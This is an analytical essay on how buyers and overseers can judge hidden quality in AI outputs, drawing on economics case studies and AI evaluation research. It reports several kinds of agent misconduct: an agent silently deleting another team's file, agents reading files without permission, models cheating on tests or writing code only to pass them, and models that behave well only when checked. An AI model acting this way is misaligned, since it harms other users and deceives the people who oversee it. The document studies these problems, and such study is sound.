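- **Reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.** In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The user would see the free space she had asked for. The other team would discover the loss when it needed the file.
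- **Crossing a boundary.** If an agent opens files it has no permission to read and then does the job well, the result may look perfectly normal. The user would need a reliable log to find out.

Only some of this is undertreatment. The agent that deleted the file did free up the space, and the harm fell on someone else.

Telling agents not to cheat helps show whether they cheat because they misunderstand the rules or for some other reason. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so much of the cheating may have come from models treating anything not forbidden as allowed. But eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when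 told not to. Those models had been given the rule, so a habit learned from training that rewarded finishing the task is a more likely explanation than misunderstanding.

### More work than the task needed

Overtreatment is easiest to recognize when the task is trivial. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early reasoning model that worked through 13 solutions when asked to add 2 and 3. On harder questions, extra reasoning often improves the answer, so its length alone doesn't prove overtreatment.

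Training can make answers longer than they need to be. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the increase in reward during RLHF came from models writing longer answers. A company that charges by the token earns more when its models produce longer outputs, while one that charges a flat monthly fee saves money when its models do less. These incentives don't prove that any company deliberately made its models do too much or too little.

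Outsiders can also cause the waste. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes an attack that makes an agent use its tools repeatedly, raising the cost of a request by a factor of up to 658. The agent still completes the task, so a customer who looked only at the result would notice nothing wrong.

Unlike the driver who was sold a new engine, a customer of an AI service can give the same task to a cheaper model, or to the same model with a lower limit on its reasoning, and compare the results. If the cheaper version works just as well on a sample of her tasks, she has probably been paying for more than she needs. This comparison works only for tasks whose results she can judge.

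### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Some evidence, such as the full reasoning of a private model, is available only inside the company that makes it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These inspectors mainly study the risks of powerful models, so they are unlikely to check customers' bills.

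| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | Agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic used its right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, whereas people reading an AI system's report on its own tests usually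 don't know when evidence has been left out.

The inspectors also found a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report that outsiders could not have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just under two, with a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

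Companies can also limit what inspectors examine. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover. The later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plan for preventing another incident were out of scope. However, when METR pointed out that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more data.

Financial auditors work under rules about conflicts of interest, and other bodies license and oversee them. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that people who assess AI systems have no equivalent rules yet, and that liability is largely unsettled when a system passes an assessment and later causes harm. Many assessors also do business with the companies they might assess. Gray Swan, for example, funds its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

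METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. It therefore meets one condition that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, but not another, because the company still decides which inspectors to admit. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. He adds that some METR staff have close social ties to AI companies' employees, which METR discloses, and that an accountant with similar ties might have to step aside.

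An inspector who could lose access has a reason to be lenient. METR's criticism of Anthropic's wording is some evidence that METR hasn't been lenient, but readers can't check its conclusions against the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### Failures that leave no record

Inspectors and users can report only the failures they notice. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 unverified reports from people who say an AI agent misbehaved, and an AI model sorted them into overlapping categories. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the site counts 1,566 reports of overeagerness and 622 of destructive actions, but only 84 of excessive exploration and 15 of hidden backdoors. A user soon notices that her files are gone, but she may never notice a backdoor or an agent that read ten times as many files as it needed to. The counts therefore don't show which problems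 are most common.

The amount of cheating found also depends on how closely people look. NIST, the American standards agency, reviewed agents' records from a set of cybersecurity tasks and identified only four cases in which an agent had found the solution online. Kouremetis puts this at 0.3% of the records. In his own audit, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating when the instructions didn't forbid it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because he tested other models, counted more kinds of cheating, and took the percentage of successes rather than of all attempts. But a buyer who relied on the apparent results of his tests would have thought the models solved 41.5% of the tasks, when they solved 26.1% without cheating. Closer auditing has limits too. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and AI models can be unreliable at detecting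 cheating.

A fall in complaints can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a service makes 1,000 obvious mistakes and 1,000 hidden ones each month, and customers report 20% of the obvious ones and 0.2% of the hidden ones. The company receives 202 complaints. If it then halves the obvious mistakes but not the hidden ones, complaints fall to 102. The service appears about twice as reliable, but it still makes 1,500 mistakes a month, and two-thirds of them are now hidden.

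## Case studies of tests that make hidden quality visible

Complaints and bills reveal few hidden mistakes because most customers have no way to look for them. A testing technology is an instrument, label, certificate or program that lets a buyer check a quality she previously had to take on trust. It turns a credence attribute into a search attribute if she can use it before she pays, or into an experience attribute if it works only afterwards. METR's first trial did the latter for the time that AI saved programmers.

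A cheaper version of an existing test can be enough to make hidden quality visible. A car owner who can't justify paying a second garage $800 to confirm a diagnosis may gladly buy a $30 device that reads the same fault from the car's computer.

Four questions help in deciding how far to rely on a test:

- What does it measure?
- Who runs it?
- What does it cost?
- What happens to the qualities it leaves out?

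### Rewarding what a test measures

A test can make the qualities it leaves out worse, because people rewarded for doing well on it spend less time on everything else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

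In a simple version of their model, a teacher chooses how many hours to spend on tested skills and how many on untested ones. Both kinds of teaching are equally tiring, so her effort depends only on her total hours. The school pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus for test scores, which works out at a fixed amount for each hour she spends on tested skills. Moving an hour from untested to tested skills therefore raises her pay without tiring her more, so she gains by moving every hour, however small the bonus is. If students need both kinds of teaching, the school does better to pay only the fixed wage, provided she will do some work without a bonus.

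Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time. Another remedy is to split the job. One teacher could earn a bonus for teaching basic skills, and another could teach higher-level thinking for a fixed wage.

An AI developer can't copy the fixed wage, because a model learns nothing from a reward that never changes.

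In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that after the US government introduced report cards for nursing homes, the homes improved on the reported qualities and got worse on others, much as the theory predicts. Lu found no sign that they had cut staff or other resources for care, which suggests that they had moved effort from the unreported qualities to the reported ones.

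Nursing homes also improved temporarily while inspectors were there. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that on the day of the largest response, nurses at an average home worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual and nursing assistants worked 6.6 more. Nearly all the changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. An AI model that detects a test could similarly perform better only while it is being tested.

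Nursing home ratings can exaggerate how good every home is and still help families choose between them. Chen and Dillender used the distance from patients' houses to highly rated homes to separate the effect of a home from the health of the people who chose it. They found that staying in a home with an above-median rating reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The link between ratings and survival was stronger among homes that increased their staffing less during inspections.

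### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Diners usually can't see a restaurant's kitchen, and someone who falls ill may not know which meal caused it. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored kitchens for years, but in 1998 the county introduced grade cards that were displayed in restaurant windows.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards. The fall in admissions mattered most, because inspectors could have raised the scores by becoming more lenient.

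Later research casts doubt on whether the cards reduced hospital admissions. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced, so illness was already falling from a peak. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. They did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue.

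In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants in neighboring counties too. The outbreak seems a simpler explanation, since it would produce the same pattern even if the cards had no effect.

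The cards also gave restaurants a reason to care about small differences in their scores. For most violations, inspectors deduct a set number of points, but for eleven they can choose between two and four. If a kitchen with 92 points has one of these violations, it gets an A if the inspector deducts two points and a B if the inspector deducts four. *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020) found that restaurants in this position were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction, even compared with cleaner restaurants. Where the choice affected the grade, manipulation probably improved it in 27% of inspections.

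New York City budgeted $3.2 million for its own grading system, which increased the cost of its food safety program by about 19%. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that a good score there predicted little about how clean a restaurant would be later. The system also drew inspectors away from more serious hazards to settle disputes about grades.

### Malaria tests and antibiotics

A rapid blood test lets a clinic check whether a patient with a fever has malaria before treating her. Many clinics in Africa used to give feverish patients malaria drugs based on symptoms alone, so a patient who recovered couldn't tell whether she had needed them.

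*Scale-up of Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests and Artemisinin-Based Combination Therapy* reports that almost every published study found a significant drop in unnecessary use of malaria drugs after clinics that had relied on symptoms began using rapid tests. But health workers often ignored the results, partly because they feared that a negative test might be wrong. In trials, withholding malaria drugs from feverish children who tested negative did not increase their risk from malaria.

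Rapid malaria tests also affected the prescribing of antibiotics, which they weren't designed to guide. *Impact of introduction of rapid diagnostic tests for malaria on antibiotic prescribing* combines nine studies of 522,480 patients in six countries.

| Patients | Share given antibiotics |
|---|---|
| In groups without the new tests | 53% |
| In groups with the new tests | 59% |
| Positive malaria test | 40% |
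| Negative malaria test | 69% |

The increase was larger in some places. *Reduction of anti-malarial consumption after rapid diagnostic tests implementation* found that the share of patients given antibiotics in Dar es Salaam rose from 49% to 72% after clinics introduced the tests. *The Impact of Introducing Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests on Fever Case Management* found significant increases in seven of the settings it covered.

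A negative test rules out malaria but leaves the health worker with a sick patient and no diagnosis. Some of these patients may have had bacterial infections, which the test can't identify. The test reduced overtreatment with malaria drugs, but it may therefore have increased overtreatment with antibiotics.

### Organic labels and trust in the certifier

Shoppers can't practically have a carrot tested to find out whether it is organic. Caswell (1998) explains in *How Labeling of Safety and Process Attributes Affects Markets for Food* that a truthful label turns this credence attribute into a search attribute, because shoppers can read the label before they buy.

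The label is only as reliable as the organization behind it. The certifier has to set the standard, visit farms and act against cheats. The shopper sees none of this, so she has to trust the certifier instead of each farmer. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on certification, considers whether certifiers necessarily report accurate and unbiased information. The pollution auditors in Gujarat did not do so when the factories they audited chose and paid them.

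Companies also prefer to label their products' good qualities. Caswell notes that a rule can require a company that advertises a food as high in fiber to list its fat and cholesterol too. An AI company that publishes only its best test results similarly leaves buyers without information about where its product does worse.

Even an accurate certificate can do more harm than good if it is expensive, as Creane, Jeitschko and Sim showed in a theoretical model. For example, suppose half of all apples are organic, and shoppers value an organic apple at $3 and an ordinary one at $1. Without labels, every apple sells for $2. If certification costs 80 cents per apple, organic farmers will pay for it, because they then keep $2.20 instead of $2. But if farmers grow the same apples as before and the same shoppers eat them, certification has only added a cost. It is more worthwhile if the higher price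 leads more farmers to grow organic apples.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Most people can't follow a long mathematical proof, so they have to trust the mathematicians who have read it. A proof checker such as Lean removes much of this need. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it. Anyone can run the check without understanding the argument or knowing who wrote it. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) gives this as an example of easy checking, whereas an ordinary written proof is hard to check.

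Two results from 2026 show how useful computer checking is when AI systems write the proofs. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about shapes that arise in optimization problems. The researcher Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) described it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Both proofs passed a computer check, so readers don't have to rely on the reputation of OpenAI or its models to know that they are correct.

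The check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what people think it means.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official prize problem allows such a force, but many people would also want to know what happens without one. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (Terence Tao, November 2026) explains that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for that case in November. Someone who knew only that a computer had checked a proof about Navier–Stokes wouldn't know which of these theorems the proof established.

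The Hirsch conjecture has more than one version too. The original version was that a path of at most *n* − *d* edges joins any two corners of a *d*-dimensional shape with *n* flat sides. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010. The polynomial version allows longer paths, up to some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*. If someone had written *n* − *d* in the formal statement by mistake, Lean could have accepted a valid proof that the original version is false, which mathematicians already knew.

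Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the reader must know the subject and be able to follow the formal definitions. An AI system rewarded for any proof that passes could make its task easier by choosing a weaker statement, so the person who wants the theorem should write the statement or have an independent expert check it.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. Cunningham points out that it is easy to check whether code passes a specific test, but hard to check whether it does everything its specification requires.

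Even a program that just adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion, so a thousand tests cover almost none of them. Passing those tests is still good evidence that the program works if the programmer was trying to write one that adds, because most mistakes would show up quickly. It is much weaker evidence if an AI system wrote the program only to pass the tests, since the program could simply store the thousand expected answers and return them.

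AI systems do exploit tests. Wen and colleagues rewarded models for passing two simple tests, and the models learned to write faulty programs that also passed the judges' own tests. Most of Vaid's agents wrote code to pass a faulty test after seeing a teammate get away with it. Keeping some tests secret helps, as it does with forecasters, but a secret test can still miss a flaw that nobody thought to look for.

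Honest code can also pass every test and be unfit to merge into a project that other programmers share. Suppose an AI system adds refunds to the concert hall's ticket program by copying 300 lines from the sales page. Refunds work, and every test passes. But anyone who later changes how the hall calculates prices will have to change both copies, and if they miss one, customers will get the wrong refund. A maintainer who reads the code would probably reject it.

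Tests rarely measure whether code is easy to read and change, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that a model rewarded only for passing tests will neglect these qualities. The growth in review time that Faros AI recorded is consistent with this, but the data don't show how much of the extra time was spent on code that had passed its tests.

Cunningham recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it, such as a program and its tests. He expects people to extend this to other documents by attaching a checklist of properties that AI models have verified, such as the accuracy of a legal memo's citations. This makes checking easier, but if the answer is based on a misreading of the request, the tests may be too. A separate reviewer can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

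### AI buyers that inspect and forget

Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't tell what it is worth to her until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. *Conditional Recall* (2025) presents a hypothetical solution, a pill that makes a buyer forget the information if she decides not to buy it.

An AI agent doesn't need a pill, because the operator of the market can erase what it has read. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tested this in a simulated market that sold passages from 725 research papers. The process had four steps:

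1. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget.
2. Sellers' agents reply with complete passages and their prices.
3. The buyer's agent reads the passages and decides which to buy.
4. The market erases the others from its memory and the agent answers the question using only what it bought.

In one experiment, the agents chose among three passages, one of which was sure to answer the question. The table shows how their choices changed when they could read the passages instead of only the paper and section titles.

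| Model | Bought only the right passage | Bought only other passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17 points | −15 points |
| Llama 2 | +18 points | −7 points |
| GPT-3.5 | +5 points | −3 points |

Inspection also led to better answers for the same money, especially when agents spent more. Without it, answers stopped improving after an agent spent about $50. These models are now several generations old, and some chose passages partly by the order they saw them in, so newer models might benefit more.

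The seller, however, has to trust that the agent really forgets. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes running both sides' agents inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to stop anyone outside from reading or changing what a program does. An inventor's agent could then describe an invention in full to an investor's agent. If they agreed on a deal, the program would release the contract. Otherwise, it would delete everything. The hardware can also prove which program it is running.

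This works only if the agents respond sensibly to the proof. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten models acting as agents for inventors. Another model scored how much they disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment isn't secure | 0.303 |
| The environment is secure, with no proof | 0.445 |
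| The environment is secure, and the proof is valid | 0.468 |
| The environment is secure, but the proof is invalid | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the proof was invalid, but their responses to a valid one varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. On average, an unsupported claim of security had a much larger effect than adding a valid proof. The experiment didn't use secure hardware, and the "proof" was just a message reporting the result of a check. Staying cautious was therefore correct, although the models had no way to detect this.

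Inspection lets a buyer judge whether information is relevant, but she may still not know whether it is misleading. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give a numerical example that could describe a shop owner worried about a supplier. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier will go bankrupt. A seller tells her that the supplier's accountant has suddenly left, which raises her estimate to 40%. The seller also knows that the accountant left to look after a sick parent, which would lower her estimate to 20%. The first fact alone seems more valuable than both together because it changes her estimate more, so the seller has a reason to leave out the second. An AI system rewarded for answers that seem informative has the same reason to omit context.

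Their remedy is to let other sellers offer information about the first seller's information before the buyer decides. Her agent could then buy the explanation for the accountant's departure from someone else. The agent must also keep what it buys at this stage for the final decision. For example, someone who learns that raw beans are toxic might decide to eat rice, unless she also remembers that boiling removes the toxins. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that an ideally rational buyer who hasn't yet seen what is on offer would prefer this procedure to any other in which she can use only the information she pays for. They also adapted the idea to training AI systems, but consider that version still imperfect.

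## How the class of an output changes with the evaluator and with AI capability

Anyone with a proof checker can confirm a theorem that other people have to take on trust. Other outputs work the same way. Whether a quality is a search, experience or credence attribute depends on who is judging it, which tools she has and how much she can spend. For a particular evaluator, a quality is:

- a search attribute if she can afford to check it before using the output
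- an experience attribute if she can afford to check it only after use
- a credence attribute if she can't afford to check it at either time

Whether a review is worth paying for depends on the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose the concert hall manager thinks there is a 2% chance that a new version of her ticket program leaks customers' data, and a leak would cost the hall $20,000. A review that is certain to find any leak in time is worth up to $400, so she should pay an engineer $150 to do it. If she thinks the chance is only 0.5%, the review is worth $100, and it makes more sense to take the program's security on trust.

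A check she can afford may still mislead her, as when METR's developers misjudged how much time AI had saved them.

### One code change, three evaluators

The manager asks an AI system to add a feature that lets customers transfer tickets to friends, and the system changes 400 lines of the program. Three people each have an hour to check the change. The manager can't program. A senior engineer can read and run the code. A second engineer is just as skilled and also has a verifier, a program that checks whether code always obeys a rule written in a formal language.

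| Attribute | Manager | Senior engineer | Engineer with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial transfer works | Search | Search | Search |
| The program keeps email addresses private | Credence | Search | Search |
| No seat ever has two owners | Experience | Experience | Search |
| Discounted season tickets can't be transferred | Search | Experience | Experience |

All three can transfer a trial ticket and see it arrive. But suppose the program also sends all customers' email addresses to the friend's browser, which doesn't display them. Either engineer would notice this in the code, but the manager might never find out.

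If two friends accept the same ticket at the same instant, the program might give the seat to both. This might happen only once in thousands of transfers, so the senior engineer could easily miss it, and the hall would then find out when two people arrived for one seat. The verifier can check every possible order of events.

The manager is the best judge of the season tickets because she knows the hall's rules and the engineers don't. Expertise in programming doesn't make someone a better judge of everything a program does.

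A verifier helps only with rules that somebody has written down. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) points out that describing everything you want from a program in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program. Another comment says that checking someone else's code can be harder than writing your own, because they may not write in ways you understand.

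### Measured gaps between evaluators

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues used GPQA, a multiple-choice test of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to measure how much expertise matters. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing would have given them 25%, so for them the correctness of an answer was close to a credence attribute.

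The best model tested at the time, GPT-4, scored 39%. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90%, well ahead of the experts. When an expert and one of these models disagree about such a question, the expert is now more likely to be wrong than the model.

On longer pieces of work, experts can still see differences that automatic scoring misses. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes giving these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work. Graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

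An earlier round with 11 tasks produced the opposite mismatch. GPT-6 Astra ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but both models averaged 65% when graded by hand (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can mislead. Many benchmarks compare new models with earlier ones instead of with people, and many include only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that developers who do this neglect whatever the benchmark leaves out.

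A company choosing between the two newer models could read the index for free, but it would need many hours of expert work to find the 17-point difference. It might not find the same difference on its own tasks, since Epoch tested only a few tasks from one workplace. Using an AI grader would be cheaper but risky, because the models in Epoch's test rated their own output above better human work.

### Two opposing shifts

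As AI improves, it produces more and harder work than evaluators can check. It also makes checking easier, for example by finding bugs or helping someone write a formal proof. Whether outputs become easier or harder to evaluate overall depends on which effect is larger.

If a team of engineers has 50 hours a week to review code and receives 100 changes that each take an hour to check, it can check half of them. If AI then increases the number of changes to 1,000 a week and better tools cut the time per check to 15 minutes, the team can check 200, which is four times as many as before but only 20% of the total. The number of unchecked changes rises from 50 to 800. The share the team can check falls whenever output grows by a larger factor than checking time shrinks.

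Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this gap to widen across the economy. In their model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
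| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The theory fits the early history of generative AI. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can often judge in seconds. They worry most about the runaway risk zone, where the important qualities are credence attributes. A company may profit from using unverified work in this zone if other people bear most of the harm.

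They also expect the supply of good evaluators to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer people who can later check AI outputs. Senior experts may speed this up by turning what they know into training data for the AI systems that replace them.

These predictions depend heavily on the assumption that verification remains limited by human time. Proof checkers have already removed that limit for much of mathematics, though a person still has to read the theorem's statement. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Experiments with AI reviewers only partly support this warning. Panels of similar models repeated one another's mistakes, but some AI critics made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers.

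A similar gap could open in science if AI suggests hypotheses faster than scientists can test them. If AI helps a biologist think of 50 plausible explanations instead of five, she may choose better experiments even if she never tests most of the explanations. But she has to decide which ones to test, and she may have no easy way to check that decision.

### Judging alignment research done by AI

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many researchers hope that AI systems will do much of this work, since there may be too much of it for people to do in time. They disagree about whether people could tell if the work was good.

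#### The client who can't judge

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) argues that the main obstacle is the requester's ignorance. He uses a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible, so a more capable expert wouldn't help her. She may also hire a bad expert, because it takes some expertise to recognize a good one.

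The same problem affects training, because human judges can't reliably reward good alignment research if they can't recognize it. If they don't notice this failure, they won't try to fix it. Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

#### The air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth's earlier essay, *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), gives an everyday example of a flaw that buyers don't notice. The top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, which averaged 4.7 stars out of five, cooled some of the air in the room and used the rest to carry heat out of the window through a hose. On a hot day, warm air from outside then replaced the air it had blown out. A second hose, which brings in outside air to carry away the heat, largely avoids this. None of the reviews Wentworth read mentioned the problem.

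He concluded that companies fix the problems customers notice and leave the rest. Developing AI slowly therefore wouldn't make it safe, because extra time helps only with problems that somebody notices.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the example was weaker than it looked. He estimated that using one hose instead of two reduced efficiency by 25% to 30%, a loss many buyers might accept for the convenience. He also thought that the official US efficiency rating already accounted for the warm air.

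The rating did account for the flaw, but generously. It gave 80% of the weight to a test in which the air outside was 3°F warmer than the room and 20% to one in which it was 15°F warmer, for a weighted average difference of 5.4°F. Christiano agreed that this favored machines with one hose, but considered the method reasonable to within a few degrees. A buyer who relied on the rating without knowing the weights would have underestimated the flaw.

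Wentworth then tested the machine himself, with and without a second hose made of cardboard, and described the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (Wentworth, 2022). Both men had predicted beforehand how much the second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and the air outside.

| | Improvement from a second hose |
|---|---|
| Wentworth's prediction | About 100%, and at least 50% |
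| Christiano's prediction | 33% to 43% |
| Result with the fan on low | 10% |
| Result with the fan on high | 19% |

Both predictions were too high. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than the air outside even with the machine off, so air conditioning didn't cause most of the difference they measured. When Wentworth compared the room's temperature with the machine on and off, one hose cooled it by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F. This analysis supports his prediction, but he chose it after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence.

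Commenters pointed out that the machine had made the room comfortable with only one hose. Customers could judge comfort for themselves, but few people buy two machines and compare them, so they couldn't tell how much better a different one would have worked. Even Wentworth and Christiano, who understood the physics and had thermometers all over the room, found it hard to choose the right measurement.

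The air conditioner example shows that a flaw can persist in a popular product, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says he expects to find hidden flaws in most of the goods in his house. He thinks Christiano sees such flaws as exceptions, and that this disagreement explains most of their differences about AI. Testing a random sample of household goods could help settle part of the dispute, though it would be expensive.

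#### Checking is easier than inventing

The usual reply to Wentworth is that people can check many things they couldn't have produced. A reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that understanding an idea is generally easier than inventing it, because otherwise even someone who had solved the alignment problem would struggle to convince anyone. The reviewer suggests training AI systems to explain their work as clearly as possible, but admits that people might not be able to tell whether the explanations remained reliable on alignment research itself.

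Clear explanations also help more with some claims than with others. If an AI system points out a flaw in a safety plan, a researcher can often see whether the system is right. She learns much less from a report that it found no flaws, because she would have to search the plan herself to find out whether it missed any.

#### Research that people can test and research they can only discuss

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes a position between these two views. He argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, and distinguishes three kinds:

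| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear score | Making a model cheat less often on a test |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether debate helps judges |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out how a future system might deceive people |

A claim's accuracy is a search attribute if researchers can test the claim by experiment before relying on it. The accuracy of conceptual research is often a credence attribute, because nobody can look up the answer after the argument ends. Carlsmith notes that people have a good record of evaluating normal science but still disagree widely about philosophy and predictions of the distant future.

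He therefore proposes automating the experimental work first. AI systems could run many experiments on ways of supervising AI, and people could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research. He thinks companies will help develop these methods for commercial reasons, since they also need to evaluate AI work in fields such as biology.

AI progress has already made some conceptual research testable. When researchers proposed debate in 2018, people could mostly just argue about whether it would work, but researchers could test it once language models were able to hold a debate.

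Carlsmith also points out that people can evaluate the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. Someone who can't judge a textbook on string theory might trust it because she knows who wrote it and how. Similarly, a developer could test an AI that does research on problems with known answers, examine its internal activity, and then decide how far to trust it on other problems.

A scientist usually has good reason to think her colleagues are trying to do good research, but she has less evidence about what an AI system is trying to do. A system secretly pursuing its own goals could behave well whenever it expected somebody to check. Carlsmith treats this as a separate danger and considers it especially important to detect, because such a system could also distort the experiments meant to reveal it.

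#### Hiring AI researchers

Another answer is that using AI researchers is like hiring people. Employers often hire people who know more than they do, and accept the risk that a new employee's work looks good only because the employer can't judge it. They reduce this risk with interviews, trial projects and reviews by other experts. The risks are greater with AI, but a developer can do things an employer can't, such as giving the same system a task a thousand times with one detail changed each time, and retraining the system if she finds a problem.

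The comparison with hiring people is weakest at scale. A company that hires one bad researcher has others who may notice the mistakes. If it replaces most of them with copies of one AI system, the copies may all miss the same mistakes. An employer who could judge the daily work would also soon be disappointed by an applicant who did well only in interviews, but an AI system that behaved well only in tests might go on to do work that nobody could judge.

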